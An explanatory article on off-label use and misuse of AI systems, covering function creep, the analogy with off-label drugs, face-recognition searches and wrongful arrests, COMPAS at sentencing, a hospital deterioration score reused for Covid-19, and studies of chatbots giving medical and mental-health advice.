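# Off-label use and misuse of AI systems, and why designers fail to foresee them

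## What counts as off-label use or misuse of an AI system?

People often use AI systems for purposes that the makers neither planned for nor tested. When nobody intends harm, researchers call this *off-label use*, a term borrowed from medicine. Use that is meant to cause harm is usually called *misuse*.

A company might install an AI system to control which workers may enter its grounds, then later use it to track attendance, or to detect whether workers are wearing face masks and keeping their distance during the Covid-19 pandemic. The AI Now Institute, a US research institute that studies the social effects of AI, gives this as an example of *function creep*, the gradual spread of a system from its first purpose to others without a fresh decision or test. The company may have no bad intentions, and the attendance records may be accurate. But any tests the maker ran to check that the system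 recognises employees would provide little evidence that it can recognise a mask.

### The terms

The *provider* is the organisation that develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name. The *deployer* is the organisation that puts the system into use. In the example this is the employer, but elsewhere it might be a hospital, a police force or a school. A *user* is anyone who operates the system, at work or at home.

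A system's *intended purpose* is the use, context and conditions that its provider has stated for it. Off-label use is use outside that purpose by someone who means no harm. Misuse is use with the aim of harming, deceiving or breaking the law. Misuse can involve a task the system is meant to do, as when a swindler has a writing assistant polish a fraudulent email.

*Validation* means testing that a system performs well enough for a stated task, population and setting. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, uses an international standard's definition of validation as objective evidence that a system meets the requirements "for a specific intended use or application". Validating a system for one use therefore doesn't show that it performs well enough for another.

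Function creep is harder to identify because each step looks small. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. Koops argues that because a change of kind looks like more of the same, the public debate it should prompt often doesn't happen. For example, a door lock system that checks who may come in might later be used to check who came in late. The data hardly differ, but the system is now used to supervise staff.

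The EU's AI Act defines several of these terms, including provider and deployer. Article 3 defines a system's *intended purpose* as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. The provider sets out this purpose in the instructions, the sales and promotional material, and the technical documentation. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside that purpose which "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems".

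That second definition applies regardless of the person's intent. It covers both a nurse who tries an adult triage tool on a child and a stalker who uses a photo-search tool on an ex-partner, provided that someone could reasonably have foreseen these uses. In ordinary English, only the stalker's use would be called "misuse". UC Berkeley, commenting on a draft of the NIST framework, instead used "off label" for both beneficial extra uses and outright abuse.

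### Off-label drugs

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for particular conditions, and the official label lists them. Doctors may lawfully prescribe it for other conditions, or for groups of patients whom the trials left out, such as children. The Supreme Court, quoted in *Informed Consent and Shared Decision-Making*, regarded this as "an accepted and necessary corollary" of a system in which the FDA regulates products without interfering in medical practice. However, the law forbids marketing a drug for an unapproved use, as *Guardrails for avoiding harmful medical product recommendations and off-label promotion* (2024) explains.

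Off-label prescribing of drugs is common. In *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, Radley and colleagues (2006) used a national US sample from 2001 to match each prescription for 160 widely prescribed drugs to the diagnosis behind it. They found that 21% of uses were off-label, and that 73% of those had little or no scientific support. For gabapentin, a drug for nerve pain and epilepsy, 83% of use was off-label.

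A newer estimate of how common off-label prescribing is depends heavily on the method of counting. Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, analysed about 1.6 million US prescriptions from 2016 to 2021. If a prescription counts as on-label whenever the patient has *any* condition on the drug's label, 25% were off-label. If the drug must have been prescribed for a condition on its label, the figure is about 44%. The first test is surely too generous, because it counts a prescription as on-label even when the doctor prescribed the drug for a different condition. But the conditions come from household interviews, so an on-label prescription would look off-label if people forgot to mention the condition it was for. Chinese studies vary even more, from under 3% of prescriptions to over 60% in those that *Off-label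 drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)* collects.

Does it hurt patients? Eguale and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*, followed 46,021 primary-care patients in Quebec. Off-label prescriptions made up 11.8% of the total, and 80.9% of them lacked strong evidence, according to The Rheumatologist, a trade magazine that covered the study. The results, after adjustment for differences between patients and drugs, were:

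| Type of prescription | Rate of adverse events compared with on-label use | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All off-label | 44% higher | 30% to 60% higher |
| Off-label without strong evidence | 54% higher | 37% to 72% higher |
| Off-label with strong evidence | 10% higher | 12% lower to 38% higher |

The last row is compatible with no difference, although it doesn't rule out a moderate one. The study is observational, so sicker patients may explain part of the gap. Still, the pattern suggests that the problem is mostly the missing evidence and much less the departure from the label.

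Evidence on an off-label use can stay missing because manufacturers have little reason to pay for a trial. The FDA approved trazodone in 1981, for depression only. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* (Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe, 2025) estimates that Americans filled about 24 million trazodone prescriptions in 2019, at least 85% of them off-label and most of those for insomnia. Sleep specialists' guidelines advise against using it for insomnia, while two systematic reviews concluded that it works. A proper trial might settle the matter for around $19 million, about a tenth of what the country spent on trazodone for insomnia that year. But the manufacturers already have the sales. A bad result would reduce their revenue, and because the drug is generic, a good one would also help their competitors.

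Sometimes a trial is eventually run and shows that doctors had been wrong for years. Kadiyala and colleagues cite hormone replacement therapy, which doctors prescribed to prevent heart disease until a randomised trial showed that it increased heart disease.

### How far the comparison carries

The core of the analogy seems right, in that both drugs and AI systems are tested for one use and then put to others. Schwartz, Down and colleagues (2021), in *A Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST draft, describe tools going "off-road" after release and judge that their developers are "unlikely to be aware of all the ways a given tool will be repurposed". The economics of trazodone probably carry over too, because a provider that already earns money from an untested use has little reason to pay for a test that might end it.

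The rest of the machinery around off-label drugs is mostly absent for AI.

Most AI systems never went through an approval process, so they have no official label stating what they are good for, only the provider's own description. Medical devices are the main exception, and the term "off-label" applies to them literally, as in Davis (2024), *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. Even an official label may rest on little evidence. The FDA has authorised over 1,200 AI-enabled devices, and Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, reports that 96% of them went through a route based on substantial equivalence to a device already on the market. Kim, who wants the FDA to stop treating medical AI as a device, considers this close to no test of safety or effectiveness. That judgment may be too harsh, but resemblance to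 an older product is weaker evidence than a drug trial.

When a drug is used off-label, a trained prescriber who knows the patient's case makes the decision and is accountable for it. Many AI tools go directly to the public without such an intermediary. Schwartz and colleagues write that the actual use of such tools quickly departs from their intended uses.

Radley and colleagues could arrive at 21% because prescriptions are recorded with a diagnosis. Nobody can produce the equivalent number for AI. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on three NIST workshops and 87 papers, describes an ecosystem in which each party has only part of the information. When other firms build a developer's model into their products, the developer often learns how it is used only if those firms monitor its use and report back. Employees use personal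 accounts that their employers can't see. Large chatbot companies hold conversation logs, and some have published analyses of them, but the logs rarely include the equivalent of a diagnosis code, and reading them more closely intrudes further on users' privacy.

A drug company can't widen its label by advertising, but an AI provider can widen its system's intended purpose that way, because the EU definition of intended purpose includes the uses described in promotional material.

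### Sorting the cases

Two questions separate most cases: who departs from the intended purpose, and does that person or organisation mean harm?

| Who departs | No harm meant | Harm meant |
|---|---|---|
| User | A child with a speech impairment practises talking to a smart speaker | A pupil has an image editor undress a classmate's photograph |
| Deployer | An employer has its gate-entry system track attendance | A political consultant sends voters calls in a cloned voice of President Biden |
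| Provider | A company advertises its system for a task on which it has run no tests | (see below) |

The provider's row is odd because, under the EU wording, a company that advertises a new use changes the intended purpose instead of departing from it. It has still gone beyond what it validated. If a company sells an app for undressing photographs, the abuse is the intended purpose, and the buyers are using the product as directed. The last cell has no example because neither "off-label" nor "misuse" describes that case very well.

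The other boundaries can also be unclear. The employer who starts tracking attendance may want to improve punctuality or find a pretext to dismiss a union organiser, and the software would run identically in both cases. It can also be hard to tell who departed from the intended use. For example, when an employee pastes company work into a personal chatbot account, the employer has not deployed the chatbot.

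The sorting is worth doing anyway, because the remedies differ. A clear warning might stop the honest employer and will do nothing about the consultant. (It also bears on who is legally responsible.)

### Systems sold for almost anything

This scheme depends on a system having an intended purpose. Regulators approve drugs for specific conditions, but a *general-purpose system*, such as a chatbot, can do many tasks, and its provider sells it without one fixed purpose. The AI Act defines such systems partly by their "capability to serve a variety of purposes". If the provider offers help with nearly everything, nearly every use is on-label. For example, confiding in a chatbot as if it were a therapist is not obviously off-label, because the company offers conversation about whatever is on the customer's mind.

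Two narrower boundaries remain. One is the *usage policy*, the provider's rules on what customers may and may not do with the system. The other is validation, meaning whether anyone has checked that the system does this task well enough for these people in this setting. The two boundaries roughly coincide for the gate-entry system, but a chatbot's provider permits a huge range of uses that nobody has tested. Given the Quebec results, those uses seem like the ones to worry about, even though "off-label" is a poor name for them.

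Specialised systems may also be used without adequate testing. Reva Schwartz, quoted by NIST, said that many AI applications have been tested too little, or not at all, even in the context their makers intended.

### Unplanned uses that helped

None of this makes off-label use bad in itself. Respondents in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* disagreed about a rule that healthcare professionals should use AI only for its designed purpose. Some wanted to keep to the evaluated use. Others feared the rule would stifle innovation, and one wondered about a kind of off-label approval.

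Smart speakers are a good example for the second camp. Amazon sold its Echo as a hands-free household gadget. In *Accessibility Came by Accident*, Pradhan, Mehta and Findlater (2018) analysed 346 customer reviews that mentioned users with disabilities, and interviewed 16 people with visual impairments who used such devices. People with a wide range of disabilities found the speaker useful, including for purposes the researchers had not expected, such as speech therapy and support for caregivers. Reviews are a skewed sample, since people who gave up on the device may never have written one, so the study shows that the benefit exists but not how common it is.

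The other example is AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind trained to predict the shape of a single protein chain. Soon after the company released the code in 2021, outside researchers found that they could feed in two chains as though they were one, with an artificial link or a gap between them, and often get a good prediction of how the two proteins bind. Trazodone's manufacturers never did anything equivalent for insomnia, but within months DeepMind had trained a version specifically for protein complexes, tested it against the improvised method, and found the new version more accurate.

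## What goes wrong when a single-purpose AI system is put to another use?

DeepMind retested its protein model before relying on it for protein complexes. People who reuse an AI system without retesting it are relying on the original test, so it matters what that test established.

To validate a system, testers choose a specific question, such as whether the face at the gate belongs to the person named on the badge. They collect examples with known answers, from a particular group of people and in a particular form, such as well-lit photographs of employees. They set a *threshold*, the score above which the system reports a match. Then they count the errors, and somebody decides whether that many is tolerable, given the harm an error would do. This establishes only that the system has a certain error rate, and that the rate is acceptable for that purpose, when the question and threshold are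 the same and the people and inputs are similar.

*The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of validity that tests can support. *Internal validity* means that a system behaves as it does because of its intended design, not a confounding factor. *External validity* means that its performance carries over to other people and conditions. Reuse mostly threatens external validity, so a reused system can give bad answers even if it has no bugs.

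### Five things that can change

The most basic change is to the question the system is used to answer, because it can make even a correct answer irrelevant. A score that estimates who will commit another crime doesn't estimate how much punishment someone deserves, however accurate it is. Most of the other changes make a system wrong more often or make its errors matter more.

Using a system on a new population can cause trouble in two ways. The new people may differ from the tested ones in some respect that matters to the system, as children differ from adults. What the system detects may also be rarer or more common among them, which changes how likely an alert is to be right even if the system's error rates stay the same. Suppose an alarm catches half of the patients who are about to deteriorate and goes off falsely for 5% of the rest. Among 1,000 patients of whom 20 deteriorate, it gives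 10 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so about one alarm in six is right. If 250 of the 1,000 deteriorate, it gives 125 correct alarms and about 38 false ones, so more than three in four are right.

The population a system is used on can also change without anyone deciding on a new use. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike in sepsis alerts* describes hospitals that kept using a sepsis alarm for sepsis while their patient population changed.

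A new use can also change the input. A face matcher converts a face in an image into a string of numbers, called a template, and compares it with stored templates. If the software finds a face in a pencil drawing, it scores the drawing just as it would a passport photograph, and the operator may see no sign that the system was never tested on drawings.

The choice of threshold trades missed cases against false alarms, and the right balance depends on the use. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) collects results for the Deterioration Index, a score from Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, that estimates which hospital patients are about to get worse. In one study, a threshold of 41 caught 50% of the cases of deterioration, and 6% of the alerts were correct. A threshold of 54 raised the share of correct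 alerts to 14% but caught only 24% of the cases. The lower threshold is probably acceptable if the hospital responds to an alert by sending a nurse to take another look, but probably not if it uses the score to ration intensive-care beds.

Finally, the stakes can change while the error rate stays the same. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of speech recognition. A moderately accurate voicemail transcript is useful because the recipient can work out the garbled words, but the same accuracy isn't acceptable in a court case, where exact wording matters. Similarly, the errors of a driver-assistance system become more dangerous when drivers treat it as self-driving and stop watching for the mistakes they were supposed to catch.

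### From the gate to the search

A face matcher's error figures can quickly worsen when it is put to another use. Suppose a company buys a matcher for one-to-one identity checks, in which someone at the gate claims to be a particular employee and the system compares the live face with that employee's stored photograph. Its *false match rate* is 1 in 100,000, meaning that it wrongly reports a match once in every 100,000 comparisons of two different people.

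A false match rate of 1 in 100,000 is excellent at the gate. If 10,000 people a month ask to come in and 100 of them are impostors, the expected number of impostors who get through is 100 × 1/100,000 = 0.001 a month. That is about one every 80 years, so nearly every match is genuine.

Now the police borrow the matcher to identify a stranger in a photograph, by searching a gallery of 1,000,000 people. That takes 1,000,000 comparisons, and all of them, or all but one, are between different people. The expected number of false matches is the size of the gallery times the false match rate:

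1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10

If the stranger is in the gallery and the matcher finds the right photograph, the police get about eleven matches, of which one (about 9%) is correct. If the stranger isn't in the gallery, all of the roughly ten matches are wrong. The police usually can't tell whether the stranger is in the gallery. If half of the people they look for are in it, and the matcher never misses one, fewer than 5% of all matches are correct.

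The algorithm and the threshold are the same as at the gate. Only the number of comparisons behind each answer has grown:

| Photographs searched | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one false match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (identity check) | 0.00001 | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |
| 38,500,000 | 385 | practically 100% |

The last row shows the approximate size in 2022 of FACES, a face database that a Florida sheriff's office runs for police across the state. The figure comes from *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), a complaint by the American Civil Liberties Union of Florida on behalf of a man police arrested after a search of that database.

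The police could raise the threshold, but to get only one false match in every ten searches of the million-person gallery, they would need a false match rate of 1 in 10 million, a hundred times lower. A stricter threshold also rejects more true matches, especially with poor photographs. The police can't retake old security footage, whereas an employee rejected at the gate can step closer and try again.

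This idealised calculation assumes that every pair of strangers is equally likely to match, though relatives and lookalikes match more often, and that the false match rate from posed photographs holds for whatever images the police submit. FACES is also not a repurposed gate system, since companies build matchers for searching too and can tune them for large galleries. But many searches return a list of the most similar faces, ranked by similarity, so somebody always comes top. The ACLU of Florida's lawyers add that the score beside each face measures similarity, so a score of 93% doesn't mean a 93% chance that this is the right person.

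### Would it have happened anyway?

Harm that follows a reuse may have another cause, because AI systems can also cause harm when people use them as intended. Saxena and colleagues looked for such cases, excluding abuse such as deepfake pornography, and found 261 after merging similar incidents. They attribute this kind of harm to a mismatch between the performance a task requires and the performance anyone could realistically achieve.

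Readers can ask of each case below whether the same harm would have occurred if everyone had kept to the intended purpose. If so, banning the new use would not have prevented it.

### COMPAS at sentencing

Northpointe, a US company, designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place offenders, manage them and plan their treatment. It rates a person from one to ten on three kinds of risk by comparing the person's criminal file and interview answers with data on similar people. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin had to decide whether a judge could also use it at sentencing.

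Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The report for the sentencing judge included high COMPAS scores, along with a caution against using such scores to decide the severity of a sentence or whether to imprison someone. The prosecutor relied on the scores anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed consecutive sentences totaling eleven years, six of them in confinement.

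The use of COMPAS in sentencing is the clearest example of a tool applied to a question it wasn't designed to answer. COMPAS estimates an offender's risk of reoffending and need for treatment. A sentence is also meant to punish and deter, and in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (FindLaw), the justices called the tool "a poor fit" for setting its length. It was also unclear how well COMPAS worked for Wisconsin's population, because in 2016 the state, unlike New York, had not yet validated it on its own offenders.

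The justices nevertheless upheld the sentence, because the judge had given other reasons for it. They also worried that without such scores, judges would settle many of these matters by intuition. They held that judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone, but may consider it, as one factor among several, when deciding whether the person can be supervised safely in the community. The distinction is very fine, because a judge who concludes that someone can't be supervised in the community has more or less decided on prison.

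The reuse may not have harmed Loomis, since the judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without the scores. Some of the best-known complaints about COMPAS also fail the test above. An analysis of 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, found that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones, which Northpointe disputed. If the analysis is right, the errors would also distort decisions about supervision, which is what COMPAS was for. Doubts about its accuracy apply to that original use too. A 2007 study for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there, and a 2010 follow-up judged it reliable overall, though its violence scale still fell short of the usual standard. All of these results are at least a decade old, and the justices expected the tool to change. Using COMPAS in sentencing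 didn't create those weaknesses, but it brought them into a much weightier decision. The harm that comes from the reuse itself is that risk replaces blame as a basis for the sentence.

### Police face searches

New York detectives ran a face search with a poor image of a suspected thief and got no useful results. One of them thought the suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they searched with pictures of Harrelson instead and picked a candidate from the results, whom police eventually arrested. Georgetown Law's *Clare Garvie (L'15) of the Center on Privacy & Technology Continues Groundbreaking Work on Police Facial Recognition* retells the story from Garvie's 2019 report on the practice. The police department did not dispute the facts and said it was reviewing its protocols, according to Security Sales & Integration's *NYPD Used Celebrity Lookalikes to Alter Facial Recognition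 Results, Researchers Say*.

A lookalike search looks for people who resemble Harrelson rather than the suspect. Detectives also edited images before searching, in one case by pasting another man's lips over the suspect's open mouth, and several US departments allowed searches with artists' sketches. In 2013, Klum and colleagues tested sketches by running them through a commercial matcher against 10,000 photographs. The right face was among the top 200 results only 4% to 7% of the time, compared with 2% for 200 photographs picked at random. Face matchers have improved enormously since then, but their accuracy on photographs is poor evidence of their accuracy on drawings. Any matcher searching with a sketch is also limited to what the witness remembered and the artist drew.

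Makers of face recognition software didn't always regard searching with sketches as misuse. Cognitec, whose matcher Klum and colleagues tested, promoted its software for identifying people in sketches. Under the EU's definition, that promotion would make sketches part of the software's intended purpose, however badly the matcher performed on them.

In most of the known wrongful arrests involving face recognition, the police used the system as intended, to search with a photograph of the suspect, but then treated a lead as an identification. Departments commonly forbid this. The policy in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, for example, describes results from the FACES system as "strictly investigative leads".

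The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) counted 15 people known to have suffered such an arrest in the United States as of June 2026. Counts vary by compiler, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine documented cases as of March 2026. At least one more case has emerged since the ACLU's count. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that police in Kentucky arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 for a cheque fraud at a bank where he had not been. He isn't among the people the ACLU has named. In November a federal judge let his suit go ahead, writing that the constitution forbids arrests resting on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

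Robert Dillon, the plaintiff in the Florida suit, is a crab fisherman who lives more than 300 miles from Jacksonville Beach and says he had never been there. In 2024 police were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a restaurant. A search using grainy security footage returned Dillon with a similarity score of 93%, and a restaurant employee then picked him out of a photo line-up. According to his lawyers, the officer who sought the warrant left out that the suspect was said to be a regular customer and that licence-plate readers had no record of Dillon's vehicles in the area. Prosecutors dropped the charges. These are Dillon's allegations, and the court has not yet tested them.

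The complaint explains well why the line-up doesn't independently confirm the match, even though it appears to. The search picks out whoever in the database looks most like the culprit. The police then place that person's photograph among "fillers", photographs of people who look roughly similar. Guilty or not, the person the search picked will usually look more like the culprit than any filler does, so a witness who picks the closest face repeats the algorithm's choice. More than half of the 15 known cases involved such a line-up.

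A lead can also turn into an identification as people pass it along. Yu and Wessler describe in *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests* how Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had sent the suspect's picture to a mailing list, and someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that the name came from face recognition software, but police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" the suspect as Williams.

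Fifteen or sixteen arrests is a tiny number compared with the volume of searches, since FACES alone handles over 8,000 a month. New York police records for October 2011 to April 2017 list 2,878 arrests following face searches and only five misidentifications. But the known cases are surely an undercount, because people who never learn that a search led to their arrest can't complain about it. Yu and Wessler say the Maryland police concealed the search from the court when they applied for the warrant.

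The harm may not have come from reuse in every case. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* blames police who ignored protocol, and notes that the top-ranked algorithms now show very small differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Blaming the police seems right in Osorio's case, if the detective really had nothing but the match, but it's less convincing in Dillon's. The Jacksonville Beach policy bars officers from acting solely on a search result, and the officer also had a witness. Read literally, the policy may have permitted what happened, because it didn't specify what counts as corroboration or how to run a line-up after a face search. If so, using the system as intended, to generate leads, was enough to produce the harm.

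### A deterioration score meets Covid-19

Epic built its Deterioration Index from the records of patients at three US healthcare organisations between 2012 and 2016, so none of those patients had Covid-19. KFF Health News' *'Err On The Side Of Patient Care'* (2020) reports that in spring 2020 dozens of hospitals were using the index on Covid-19 patients while still trying to find out whether it worked for those patients. Doctors said they couldn't wait months or years for validation. Epic encouraged this use in *Artificial Intelligence Triggers Fast, Lifesaving Care for COVID-19 Patients* (2020), which quotes a doctor who credits the model with helping to save lives. By May, Epic (2020) was calling it effective for Covid-19 patients and had released an update to help hospitals measure its performance.

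Even if designers fail to foresee a use, a company can later learn of it and decide to promote it, as the makers of COMPAS also did. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, a statement from equivant, which now sells the tool, presents the 2016 ruling as the court affirming COMPAS's use in sentencing.

The Deterioration Index performed better than critics might have expected. In a 2021 study of Covid-19 patients by Singh and colleagues, it had an AUROC of 0.79. The AUROC, the usual measure, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis* pools that study with others, covering 542,983 hospital stays in all, and also reports an AUROC of 0.79. It advises caution about Singh's figures because the study included only Covid-19 patients, but those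 are the right patients for judging this reuse.

The meaning of an alert changed. In Singh's study of Covid-19 patients, about 74% of alerts were correct at a threshold of 69. In a later study of other hospital patients, with a threshold of 60, only 16% were. The gap isn't exact because studies differ in what they count as deterioration, but one would expect more alerts to be correct when far more of the patients are getting worse. A hospital could reasonably have used a high score as a reason to watch a Covid-19 patient closely, but the score missed 61% of those who deteriorated, so treating a low score as a reason to relax would have been dangerous.

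Researchers at Michigan Medicine, a university hospital system, soon built a model specifically for Covid-19, which uses nine characteristics of each patient to predict who will become severely ill. It outperformed Epic's index in tests on 33,119 patients, first at their own hospital and then at 12 others, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Michigan Medicine's disease prediction tool outperformed Epic's*. Another team adapted the index itself to Covid-19 patients in *Development and Validation of the COVID-19 Hospitalized Patient Deterioration Index* (2023), which notes that Epic had not developed it to predict these patients' respiratory decline.

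The index has also performed poorly at the task Epic designed it for. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores over 362,926 hospital stays. The best, a machine-learning model called eCARTv5, had an AUROC of 0.895. The National Early Warning Score, which uses no AI, had 0.831, and Epic's index had about 0.80. It is also unclear whether such scores help patients. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* cites a review that found only one randomised trial with individual patients, in which the score made no significant difference to transfers into intensive care.

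By the test above, many of the problems with using the index for Covid-19 apply to any use of it. The hospitals still took a risk in reusing it, since they couldn't have known in April 2020 that it would rank Covid-19 patients about as well as others. Whether the reuse harmed any patients remains unknown.

### From product reviews to suicide risk

A *sentiment classifier* labels a piece of text as positive or negative. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) mentions that developers first made generic sentiment classifiers to assess product reviews, and that people later used them to predict, among other things, suicidal intent. The paper gives this example one sentence and reports no measured harm, so it illustrates a risky reuse but doesn't show what happened as a result.

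It involves all five changes, though. The classifier estimates tone, but someone who has decided to die may write calmly, while a student who writes that an essay is killing them is only complaining. The writers are no longer customers, and the texts may be private messages that assume a shared history. Very few of the messages will come from people at risk, so even a good classifier would produce mostly false alarms unless the threshold were very strict, and a strict threshold would miss people. The stakes change most of all. A shop gauging whether customers like a kettle can misread one review in ten and still get a usable average, because many of the errors cancel out. Correct readings of other messages don't make up for misreading one from someone in danger.

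## What happens when people use general chatbots as doctors, therapists or lawyers?

COMPAS and the Deterioration Index were each designed for one task and later used for another. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT was never limited to a single task, and its users choose one each time they type. Many ask for help that people used to seek from a doctor, a therapist or a lawyer.

### How many people do this

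More than 5% of all ChatGPT messages are about healthcare, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026). United Nations University puts ChatGPT's traffic at over 2.5 billion messages a day, so more than 125 million of them would be about healthcare. OpenAI counts more than 40 million people a day who ask ChatGPT about health. The category includes questions about insurance bills as well as questions about chest pain.

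Estimates of how many Americans use chatbots for health vary widely. A 2026 poll by KFF, a US health-policy research organisation, found that 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year, as *CARE-Bench* (2026) reports. An OpenAI survey found that three in five had used AI tools for their health or healthcare within three months. OpenAI asked a wider question and has an interest in a high number, so KFF's figure seems safer to rely on. Outside the US, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) examined conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found that health and wellness was central to personal use in all four countries.

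Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, used a narrower definition in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). It ran an automatic classifier on a sample of a million conversations to find people asking what they should do in their own lives, excluding requests for general information. About 6% of conversations qualified, and 27% of those were about health and wellness, or roughly 1.6% of all conversations.

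Anthropic's post doesn't give the share for legal questions, but law was not among the four largest topics, and the smallest of those, personal finance, had 11%. Legal guidance therefore made up less than about 0.7% of conversations. However, when Stanford researchers rated a separate set of Claude conversations for how much was at stake, legal and financial guidance scored highest, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*.

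Estimates of how often people use chatbots for emotional support depend mostly on what counts as support. An earlier Anthropic analysis, cited in *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (Shah, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), put psychotherapy and counselling at 0.34% of Claude conversations. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) used a looser category, mental-health conversations, and found a share of 3.1% among people with few symptoms of depression and 5.7% among people with more. The second group also used ChatGPT more late at night. This suggests that chatbots disproportionately receive mental-health questions from the people for whom a bad answer matters most.

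### Medical advice

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) put 222 patient questions, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?", to four chatbots through their ordinary public websites in late 2024. Physicians marked all 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one. They marked an answer "problematic" if it fell below what a specialist would write, and "unsafe" if a patient who acted on it could come to harm. The marking instructions include an example of an "unsafe" answer, advice to drink salty broth during an illness, which could hurt a newborn.

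Claude did best, with 21.6% of its answers problematic and 5% unsafe. Meta's Llama had the highest share of problematic answers, at 43.2%, and Llama and GPT-4o each gave unsafe answers 13% of the time. Only one physician marked each question, so a strict or lenient marker could shift the numbers, and the researchers didn't test doctors on the same bare questions for comparison. The providers have since replaced all four models, so the rates are best read as history, but it is worth remembering that one of the faults behind them was answering at once instead of asking about the patient first.

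That fault matters because a chatbot's medical knowledge is no use if the chatbot never gets the right facts. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment on this point. In it, 1,298 people in the UK acted out written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, terrible headache. Each person had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups each got a chatbot, while the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

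The chatbots knew the answers, but most of that knowledge got lost on the way to the person:

| How often a relevant condition came up | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot reads the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot talks with a person who has the scenario | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| That person's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first drop happens largely because people left out necessary information, as they did in the opening message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The second drop happens after the chatbot has named a correct condition. It typically suggested about two conditions, only a third of its suggestions were correct, and people were hardly better than chance at picking the correct one. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot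 told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

People using a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and were worse at naming the condition. Neither the chatbots' scores on medical exam questions nor tests in which another AI model played the patient predicted these results.

The participants were acting, and someone with a real headache may describe it more fully. The models are also old. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a newer model as better at asking for context and recognising when someone needs urgent care, which should shrink the first drop. It's less clear that the second would shrink too, unless the chatbot also shows which of its suggestions matters.

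Chatbots look better when the task is narrower. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 American adults one of three chatbots in Google's health app to help them prepare for a medical appointment. Clinicians rated all three similarly high on safety. People given either of the two versions built for the task felt prepared and confident about what to ask more often than people given the third. Feeling prepared is a subjective measure, and the study compared chatbots only with other chatbots. But a doctor usually has a chance to catch a mistake in this task before it does any harm, which isn't true of advice on whether to see a doctor.

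The most recent large audit, *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), covers mental-health treatment. It used 19 case descriptions, each written three times, in the voices of a clinician, a relative and the patient, and collected 35,055 answers from 41 models. The models were mostly careful. Of 541 answers that mentioned benzodiazepines (addictive sedatives) for anxiety, 539 included a warning about dependence, a time limit or a statement that other drugs should be tried first. When the question came from a patient or relative, 95% of answers advised seeing a professional. Across all answers the figure was 85%, but human markers who checked a sample found this advice in only 74% of answers, compared with 85% for the AI judge.

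Experts disagree about many of these treatments, so the audit has no answer key and can't measure how often the models were right. The researchers also accessed the models through programming interfaces, without the instructions and safeguards that a consumer app may add.

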